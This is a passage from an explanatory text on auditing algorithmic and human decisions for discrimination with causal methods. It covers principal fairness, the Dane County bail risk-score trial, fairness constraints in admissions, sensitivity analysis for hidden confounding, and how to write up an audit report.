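| Everyone | | | 250 of 500 (50%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

The rates match in every row except the last, so these decisions satisfy principal fairness. They fail the usual statistical tests and counterfactual equalized odds.

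| Test | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate, everyone | 50% | 44% |
| Detention rate among people who committed a new crime | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| New-crime rate among detained people | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 220 (45%) |
| Detention rate among people who would commit a crime if released | 190 of 290 (66%) | 160 of 260 (62%) |

The second line shows why the recorded outcome is misleading. The 250 people in Group A who committed a new crime include 150 dangerous people, 30 backlash cases whom the judge detained and 70 preventable cases whom the judge released. The judge treats each stratum the same in both groups, but the rates differ because Group A has more dangerous people, whom the judge detains most often. The rates in the last line differ for a similar reason, because people who would commit a crime if released include both dangerous and preventable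 cases.

If nobody could commit a crime while detained, the dangerous and backlash strata would be empty and the two counterfactual criteria would coincide. If both groups had the same mix of strata, decisions that satisfy principal fairness would also pass all the ordinary statistical tests. Imai and Jiang don't expect equal mixes in practice, because discrimination affects people's circumstances and circumstances affect crime. This effect of discrimination is also the main weakness of their criterion as a measure of justice, because the judge's higher detention rate for Group A would count as fair even if past discrimination were the only reason that Group A contains more dangerous people.

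Principal fairness can also contradict counterfactual fairness, which compares a person's decision with the one they would have received in another group. In an example from Imai and Jiang, people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with higher scores are more likely to belong to group 1 than to group 0. The strata are unrelated to either the score or the group. A judge could use either of two rules.

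| | Cut-off 0.8 for group 1, 0.4 for group 0 | Cut-off 0.4 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Detained in each stratum, group 1 | 36% | 84% |
| Detained in each stratum, group 0 | 36% | 36% |
| Detained if everyone belonged to group 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Detained if everyone belonged to group 0 | 60% | 60% |

The first rule satisfies principal fairness but explicitly depends on group membership, so an auditor looking for disparate treatment would object to it. The second rule ignores group membership but detains group 1 far more often within every stratum, so an auditor applying principal fairness would object to it. The second rule would also be hard to defend because the score in this example does not predict crime.

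*Fairness on Principal Stratum* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas by requiring counterfactual fairness only for people whose protected attribute has no effect on their own outcome. A college should not treat an applicant differently because of a leg disability, but a coach choosing runners may take it into account. The strata here depend on how the attribute affects the outcome, not on how the decision does, which again raises the question of what it means to change someone's race or sex. Nobody can observe who belongs to the protected stratum, so Li and colleagues derive bounds on how far an algorithm violates the requirement, and a way to correct it while changing as few decisions as possible. The proposal suits the runner better than the woman who complained about the screener. If earlier employers denied her training and she would do the job less well as a result,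 the requirement would not cover her, because her sex did affect her outcome.

### What identifies the strata

The records never show anyone's stratum. A released person who commits a crime may be dangerous or preventable, and a detained person who commits none may be preventable or safe. To estimate how often the judge detains each kind of person, Imai and Jiang need two assumptions. Ignorability, now applied to the decision, means that detention is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same recorded covariates. Monotonicity means that detention never causes anyone to commit a crime, which removes the backlash stratum.

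Take one group of arrested people, half of whom have prior convictions.

| | No prior convictions | Prior convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 20% | 60% |
| New crime among released people | 10% | 40% |
| New crime among detained people | 0% | 10% |

Under ignorability, the auditor can apply the released people's rates to everyone with the same record. If the judge released everybody, ½ × 10 + ½ × 40 = 25 per cent would commit a crime, compared with 20 per cent of the people the judge actually released. If the judge detained everybody, 5 per cent would commit one. Under monotonicity, those 5 per cent are the dangerous cases, another 25 − 5 = 20 per cent are preventable and the remaining 75 per cent are safe.

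Preventable cases without prior convictions make up 5 per cent of the whole group, and those with prior convictions make up 15 per cent. The judge detained 20 per cent of the former and 60 per cent of the latter. These detentions amount to 1 + 9 = 10 per cent of the whole group, or half of the preventable cases. The same calculation gives detention rates of 60 per cent for dangerous cases and 36 per cent for safe ones. The auditor then repeats the calculation for the other group and compares the two groups' rates within each stratum.

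A structural causal model already contains the strata, because its equation for Y gives each person one result for detention and one for release. Imai and Jiang draw the stratum as a node in a causal graph, with arrows into it from historical processes such as slavery and segregation, parents' circumstances, and the person's own experiences. Race affects those experiences, but Imai and Jiang draw no arrow directly from race to the stratum because they assume that no racial group is inherently more dangerous.

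An analyst who draws the graph still needs both assumptions. The 25 and 5 per cent can be computed as the outcome rates under do(D = 0) and do(D = 1) if the recorded covariates block every back-door path from the decision to the outcome. Dividing people into strata belongs to Pearl's third level, because it depends on which pair of outcomes each person would have under the two decisions. Without monotonicity, the preventable share could be anywhere from 20 to 25 per cent.

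### A risk score for judges in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for bail hearings, rates a person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and nine factors from the person's criminal history, but not race or sex. Another formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested the assessment in what they believe was the first randomized field trial of an algorithmic risk score's effect on judges' decisions.

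In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court, and cash bail. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analysis is preliminary and covers the first hearings of 1,891 people during the first year, with 12 months of follow-up.

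The treatment is the judge's access to the score, which affects the bail decision and, through it, the arrested person's behaviour. Imai and colleagues assume that the score affects behaviour only through the bail decision. This assumption is plausible because arrested people seldom know what the judge has read, but it would fail if the score also led the judge to order monitoring.

The score had little overall effect. The judge ordered signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without it and in 705 of 948 cases with it. The published counts give these shares for cash bail:

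| Share given cash bail | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White men | 24.1% | 26.6% |

The gap between men and women grew from about 5 to 12 points, but the sample includes only 400 women, and an increase of that size is within the margin of error. The racial gap among men hardly changed. The researchers did not analyze race among women because the sample included too few women.

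These shares don't show whether the judge treated people with similar potential outcomes alike, so Imai and colleagues also estimated the gaps within principal strata. They defined the strata by the smallest bail, if any, that would prevent the bad outcome. For missed court dates, they estimated that 67 per cent of people needed no bail, 6 per cent needed up to $1,000, 7 per cent needed more than $1,000, and 20 per cent would miss a date whatever the judge did.

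Even without the score, the judge seemed more likely to impose cash bail on men than on women in the same stratum. Access to the score appeared to widen that difference. The increase was statistically significant for new violent crime in every stratum except the safe one. Among men, there was no significant change in the difference by race. Since sex is not an input to the score, any widening must come from how the judge used it, which an auditor could not discover by testing the score alone.

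The finding on sex warrants further investigation but isn't conclusive. Only 109 of the 1,891 people committed a new violent crime, and the strata depend on a statistical model. Ignorability is doubtful because the judge also read a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. When the researchers allowed for an unrecorded influence on both the decision and the behaviour, most results held, but the estimates for women became very uncertain. Monotonicity could also fail, for instance if someone steals to raise bail money.

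### Whether the score made the decisions better

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later study using slightly updated data from the same trial, avoids the strata and uses only Y(0), how a person would behave after a signature bond. A judge can then err by ordering a signature bond for someone who goes on to offend, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended. The records show only the first kind of error.

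Randomization solves this problem. The share of people who would not offend on a signature bond must be the same in both arms of the trial, apart from chance, even though nobody knows what it is. Some of these people got signature bonds, which the records show, and the rest got needless cash bail. In the first study's counts, people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime rose from 52.4 per cent of cases without the score to 53.1 per cent with it, so needless cash bail must have fallen by the same 0.7 points. The visible error, a signature bond followed by a new crime, fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. The two errors together fell by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about seven points. This calculation does not assume ignorability of the bail decision or monotonicity.

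Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for covariates and found no significant change in the judge's errors for any of the three outcomes. But the judge did pay some attention to the score, disagreeing with its recommendation in 30 per cent of cases without seeing it and in 25 per cent after seeing it.

The researchers then asked how the recommendations would have performed if the court had followed them automatically. No arm of the trial did this, so the data give only a range of possible results. The range still shows that following the recommendations automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, especially for non-white people. In the cases that the judge decided without the score, the recommendation was cash bail 36 per cent of the time, while the judge imposed it 25 per cent of the time. Llama 3, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, was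 also harsher than the judge when given the same inputs.

An auditor who tested only the recommendations would thus have described a harsher system than the one operating in Dane County. One county's results may not apply elsewhere, but Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This strengthens the case for choosing as the estimand the effect of the screener's presence on the gap in final decisions.

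### When a fairness definition becomes a design rule

An institution that fails one of these tests might rebuild its system to pass. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines the consequences of doing so under definitions based on the effects of decisions, such as principal fairness, and definitions based on the effects of protected attributes, such as counterfactual and path-specific fairness. For most of these definitions, the paper proves that a policy built to comply is almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that everyone in a stated set of decision-makers would prefer some other available policy.

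Their example is a college with a limited number of places that sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and scores. Each decision-maker values an admitted applicant at

(chance of graduating if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

where λ is zero or more and measures how much that person values diversity. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each definition produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some alternative with the same number of places.

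Counterfactual fairness led to a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission. Suppose the highest chance for any combination of race and score is p. If applicants with that combination had been of the other race, they might have had any of a range of scores, and their average chance over those scores must also be p. No combination has a chance above p, so every score in the other group must have a chance of exactly p. By the same argument in reverse, everyone in the first group also has a chance of p. If the college also recorded age, which race does not affect, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

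A lottery can admit fewer underrepresented applicants and produce fewer graduates than another policy, as a hypothetical example shows. A college has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from a majority group and 100 from an underrepresented group. If admitted, 90 per cent of well-prepared applicants graduate, as do 50 per cent of the others. The majority group has 60 well-prepared applicants, and the underrepresented group has 40. On average, a lottery admits 50 people from each group, and 70 of the 100 students graduate. If the college instead admits all 40 well-prepared applicants from the underrepresented group, 15 others from that group and 45 well-prepared majority applicants, 55 of its students come from the underrepresented group and 84 graduate.

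Policies that satisfy counterfactual equalized odds are almost always dominated for a different reason. The college must admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group among those who would not. Any policy that is not dominated sets a cut-off for each group. The first requirement ties one cut-off to the other, and the number of places then fixes both, so the second requirement could hold only by coincidence. "Almost always" means that such coincidences are possible but vanishingly rare among the possible distributions of applicants' characteristics.

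The theorem assumes that the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, so that they differ only over the balance between groups. It also assumes that applicants' expected value to the college varies smoothly rather than bunching at a few levels. Policies that meet a weaker definition, which requires only that rejected applicants from each group would have graduated at equal rates, are not always dominated, but they are in the admissions example.

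Another exception, which matters for hiring, arises if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same fixed amount. The college could then use cut-offs that differ by that amount and satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery. In De Lara's hiring equations, likewise, being a man adds exactly two years of experience. Such models also fall outside the general theorem, which requires actual and counterfactual scores to vary together without one determining the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues think fixed shifts are unusual in practice, and they are probably right. If so, analysts who assume rank preservation to compute individual counterfactuals are also relying on an unusual case.

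The result gives strong reason not to write these definitions into a system as constraints, but it matters much less for an audit finding. If a screener rejects a woman because of her name, that remains true whether or not a rule forbidding all effects of sex would produce a worse shortlist. The theorem is also based on the preferences of policymakers who care about graduates and diversity. Those preferences don't include a complainant's interest in being treated the same as an equally qualified man, and the law may protect her claim even when meeting it sets back the institution's goals.

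The preferred alternative is also not always lawful. The undominated policies generally set separate cut-offs by group, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. An auditor who finds discrimination should therefore report it without assuming that the remedy is to make the system satisfy the definition that exposed it. She can compare the lawful replacements by whom each would select, how well those people would do and what would happen to the people it turned away.

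## Testing how far the verdict depends on its assumptions

Before an auditor reports discrimination, she should find out how much the finding depends on her assumptions. In the company with a 16-point gap in shortlisting, a 10-point gap remained between men and women with the same experience. That remaining gap is a direct effect of sex only if no unrecorded factor explains it.

### What the data can contradict

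The auditor can check overlap by counting the men and women at each level of experience. She can also test a causal graph, because each missing arrow implies a pattern that should appear in the data. In the graph for the first invented company, sex affects experience and the name, and only experience and the name affect the shortlist. If the graph is right, women whose names readers take for men's should have as much experience, on average, as other women. A man and a woman who are both called Robin and have equal experience should also have the same chance of being shortlisted. If women called Robin are shortlisted less often than equally experienced men called Robin, the screener is probably detecting sex from something else in the file, and the graph needs another arrow.

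Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because several graphs can make the same predictions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* notes that records generally do not determine a unique graph. For example, referrals and experience will be associated whether referrals lead to experience or experience leads to referrals. Dates can sometimes show which came first.

| Assumption | What records can show |
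|---|---|
| Overlap | Whether it holds, by counting |
| An arrow is absent | That the assumption is wrong, if a predicted independence fails |
| An arrow points one way and not the other | Sometimes the direction, but often nothing |
| No hidden common cause | Seldom anything |
| How one person's two possible results pair up | Nothing, and ordinary trials don't help, as in the coin example |

The standard fairness model connects every pair of its groups of variables, so it predicts no independences and fits any records. Records cannot contradict ignorability given experience either, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. The ten-point direct effect therefore depends on an assumption that the company's records cannot test in either framework.

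### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. Suppose the screener also reads portfolios, which the company's log leaves out. A portfolio raises an applicant's chance of being shortlisted by 40 percentage points. At each level of experience, half of the men and a quarter of the women have one.

| | High experience | Low experience |
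|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted without a portfolio | 40% | 10% |
| Shortlisted with a portfolio | 80% | 50% |
| All women | 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50% | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20% |
| All men | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30% |

The last two rows match the company's records exactly, although this screener ignores sex. The false gap is the factor's effect on the shortlisting rate multiplied by the difference in how common it is among men and women with equal experience:

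0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

A factor with half the effect would have to be 50 points more common among men to explain the same gap.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces this reasoning to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer, which Paul Rosenbaum later put into a statistical framework. The analyst chooses a strength for the hidden factor, recalculates the effect, and increases the strength until the effect can no longer be distinguished from zero. An expert in the subject then judges whether a factor that strong is plausible.

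Rosenbaum measured the strength of hidden confounding by how much the odds of treatment can differ between two units with the same recorded covariates. He called the largest allowed ratio Γ (gamma), so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied. Among the highly experienced, 300 men and 100 women have portfolios, so the odds that an applicant with a portfolio is a man are three to one. Another 300 men and 300 women have no portfolio, so the odds for them are even. The portfolio therefore corresponds to Γ = 3. A factor that completely determined who was shortlisted could explain the gap with a Γ of about 1.7. If sex makes no difference to anyone's result, no factor with a smaller Γ could explain the gap at both levels of experience.

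Regression users can instead use the method in *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020), which makes no assumption about how hidden factors are distributed and can handle several at once. It measures how much of the variation left unexplained by the recorded covariates a hidden factor would explain. Here the portfolio would explain about 6 per cent of the remaining variation in sex and 17 per cent of that in shortlisting. For routine reporting, *sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett) offers a single number, the robustness value, which is about 10 per cent for the ten-point gap. A hidden factor that explained that share of the remaining variation in both sex and shortlisting would bring the estimate to zero, and one that explained less of both could not.

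Few judges would know whether 10 per cent is a lot, so the auditor can compare the hidden factor with a recorded one. High experience raises the shortlisting rate by 30 points and is 20 points more common among men. A hidden factor of the same strength would account for 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or six points of the gap, and leave four unexplained. To explain the whole gap, an employer would therefore have to identify a factor stronger than experience. But with 1,000 applicants of each sex, the margin of error is also about four points, so a hidden factor only as strong as experience could leave the auditor without a clear finding.

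The study of charging decisions made comparisons of this kind with criminal history and the alleged offense. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, made them for the allocation of Paxlovid, a Covid drug, asking whether patients at equal risk were equally likely to get it. They estimated risk from data collected before the drug's release, when no treatment decision could have distorted the estimates. They found a racial inequity that hidden confounders as strong as important recorded covariates could not explain. Such comparisons are of little use if the auditor has recorded nothing that matters much to the screener, because a hidden factor could then easily be stronger than everything in her file.

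### Sensitivity of fairness measures

Hidden confounding can bias estimates of the indirect and spurious parts of a gap as well as the direct part. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds for all three. They allow for hidden causes that the protected attribute shares with the outcome, with the mediators, and with the recorded confounders. They limit the strength of this confounding with a parameter similar to Rosenbaum's Γ.

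On synthetic data, the bounds contained the true effects whenever the parameter was large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden confounding were wrong. The researchers also trained a predictor to keep the worst case small. In one test, the direct effect lay between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary model and between 0.00 and 0.01 for the robust model. For drug offenders in a US survey of prisoners, the ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true effects in the survey are unknown, so this result illustrates the method but does not test it. The guarantee fails if the real confounding exceeds the chosen limit.

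In the law-school example, Kilbertus and colleagues fitted equations in which the background terms behind college grades and entrance-exam scores were independent, and built a predictor that was counterfactually fair under those equations. They then supposed that the terms were correlated, as they might be if some unrecorded advantage raised both, and measured how much predictions changed when a student's race changed. Even a small correlation noticeably increased unfairness, which then grew slowly over most of the range. The pattern was similar in data from a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service.

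In both datasets, the predictor still had a lower unfairness score than one that used every variable or one that left out only race. This comparison is uneven because the researchers scored those two by their distance from the fair predictor, not by how much changing race would alter their predictions. The analysis also never varies the assumption of rank preservation built into the equations.

Errors in the data can do as much damage as hidden causes. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, looked for three problems in 14 standard datasets:

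- an outcome label that stands in for something else, such as a performance review for the quality of an employee's work;
- people missing from the sample, such as rejected borrowers;
- another policy of the same firm that affects the outcome, such as an interest rate that makes a loan harder to repay.

Researchers trained a predictor on census data to have equal error rates across groups, then allowed for the possibility that up to 5 per cent of labels were wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population was missing from the data. Under those assumptions, the true difference in error rates could have been as large as the measure permits. This is a worst case, and knowing how the errors arose would narrow the range of possible differences.

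Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it doesn't use the outcome label. Its robustness is a reason to trust the number, but doesn't justify preferring the measure, which gives the same result for both versions of the first invented company.

An added assumption can also make a result look more certain than it is. In the COMPAS data, the label records reported reoffending, so it misses people who reoffended but were never caught. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that these errors did not depend on a person's other characteristics, the range of possible false negative rates shrank to a single value. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible, then add others to see which ones produce the result.

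### Bounds on individual effects

Even a perfectly estimated average leaves open how many people were affected. Suppose the auditor knows that 32 per cent of applicants would be shortlisted if everyone were a woman and 48 per cent if everyone were a man. The share shortlisted only as men must then lie between

max(0, 0.48 − 0.32) = 0.16 and min(0.48, 1 − 0.32) = 0.48

| | Fewest affected | Most affected |
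|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted either way | 32% | 0% |
| Only as men | 16% | 48% |
| Only as women | 0% | 32% |
| Neither way | 52% | 20% |

If we assume monotonicity, meaning that nobody would lose by being a man, the share is exactly 16 per cent. Of every 100 women, the screener rejects 68. Because confounders play no role in this company, between 16 and 48 of those 68, or 24 to 71 per cent, would have been shortlisted as men. That range is too wide to show whether a rejected woman meets the more-likely-than-not standard. Monotonicity sounds like the most favorable assumption for women, yet under it only 24 per cent of rejected women would have been shortlisted as men, the bottom of the range, so a rejected woman fails the standard.

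If the complaint concerns only the name, changing it would raise the women's shortlisting rate from 32 to 42 per cent. Between 15 and 62 per cent of the rejected women would have been shortlisted under a man's name. Using more information narrows this range, and calculating the bounds separately for high and low experience lowers the upper limit to 56 per cent.

Jin Tian and Pearl published bounds for probabilities of this kind in 2000. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove that, without further assumptions, no experiment that runs each unit once can determine these probabilities exactly, even if the experimenter can change the input to each mechanism separately. Such experiments can still tighten the bounds. In a simulation of the speeding-ticket software, recoloring the cars in the footage narrowed the bounds on the average needed to calculate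 the direct effect until only the true value remained. The bounds on an individual-level probability narrowed but still left a range. Auditors can avoid this limit by rerunning a screener if it always gives the same output for the same input.

### When the graph is wrong

All the calculations so far keep the graph fixed and vary something else, but an October 2025 method from Rho and colleagues uses the data to help choose the graph. A discovery program searches for graphs compatible with the records, and the analyst discards those that contradict background knowledge. The method then draws thousands of models that fit each remaining graph and the data, calculates the fairness measure in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

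They applied it to COMPAS, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. African-American defendants got high scores 25 percentage points more often than everyone else. The spurious effect of race was between 23 and 28 points, and the direct and indirect effects were zero. For age, the interval for the spurious effect ran from −26 to +32 points. The results for sex were inconclusive.

Both effects of race are zero in every model because the discovery program's graph has no path of arrows from race to the score. Other analyses of the same data, such as the one in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, include a path from race through prior offenses, which allows part of the gap to be indirect. Rho and colleagues instead attribute the association to hidden common causes, possibly the area where someone lives. They argue that the spurious effect is still unfair when the outcome is a program's score, because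 the program may be inferring the area. An auditor who counted only causal effects as discrimination would clear COMPAS on race using their graph, but might not using the other. The 95 per cent interval also depends on how often the method samples each kind of model, so it does not give the worst case.

In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used the same records of 299 heart-failure patients to estimate the effect of gender on death with two causal graphs. They based the first on one expert's advice and the medical literature, and used a discovery program to learn the second.

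| | Expert's graph | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect effect | −4.48% | +5.03% |
| Standard deviation of these estimates | Over 39% | Under 10% |

Both effects changed sign. Most of the covariates were mediators under the expert's graph. In the learned graph, the only remaining mediator was ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and the other mediators became confounders. The four discovery programs in the study found only 6 to 10 of the expert's 27 links.

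With standard deviations this large, the direct effect is indistinguishable from zero under either graph, so the study doesn't show a real harm under one and a real benefit under the other. The expert's graph isn't a reliable standard either, because it contains loops, which the usual discovery methods rule out. But a hospital that published only one column would have reported the effect as a harm or a benefit when its data could not determine which it was.

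Leaving an arrow out of the causal graph can hide discrimination. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, generated 10,000 credit applicants and built a direct penalty for one gender into one version of the data. They measured the share of decisions that would change if gender changed along forbidden paths only. This share was 43 per cent with the correct graph, 44.5 per cent with a superfluous arrow, and 1.2 per cent without the arrow from gender to the decision. The drop is almost automatic, because the method can't measure an effect along a direct path that the graph omits. The result still supports Imbens's view that absent arrows need the strongest defense. A hidden-confounding test would not have exposed the mistake by itself, because it also starts from a graph.

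Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that an institution publish its graph, with each path marked as allowed or forbidden, before using a system. Every decision record would then carry a digital fingerprint of that graph. This would prevent the selective publication that FairMind allows, but the graph could still be wrong. If an employer omitted the direct arrow, the results would be misleading even though the records were secure. The complainant's auditor therefore needs the data as well as the published graph, so that she can test other graphs.

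### What an audit report should state

A reader should be able to see which assumptions the verdict depends on and what evidence would change it. The essential entries for the company with the ten-point direct gap might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average change in the women's chance of being shortlisted if their applications carried men's names |
| Moment of treatment | When the screener opens the application, after experience is fixed and before any recruiter's notes |
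| Assumptions | One applicant's name does not affect another's result. Both sexes appear at each level of experience. Nothing unrecorded both influences the screener and differs between men and women with equal experience |
| Variables withheld | Portfolios, which the company did not supply. Recruiters' notes, which the auditor left out because they come after the treatment |
| Range of verdicts | Ten points against women if the assumptions hold, about four if a hidden factor is as strong as experience, and none if portfolios work as in the example |
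| What would overturn the finding | Portfolio records showing a 40-point effect and a 25-point difference between men and women, or a rerun under men's names that leaves the women's results unchanged |

An auditor using potential outcomes would state the third assumption as ignorability given experience. One using a structural causal model would attach the graph and justify each missing arrow. If she reports individual effects, she should also say how she paired each person's possible outcomes, or give bounds on the effects.

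She should write the first three entries, and choose the alternative graphs and hidden-factor strengths she will try, before she sees who was shortlisted. Otherwise she could stop the sensitivity analysis just short of the point where her client's preferred verdict fails. If the range includes both ten points and zero, she should report that the records do not settle the question and name the missing data that would. Here, she should ask the company for the portfolios or for permission to rerun the screener.
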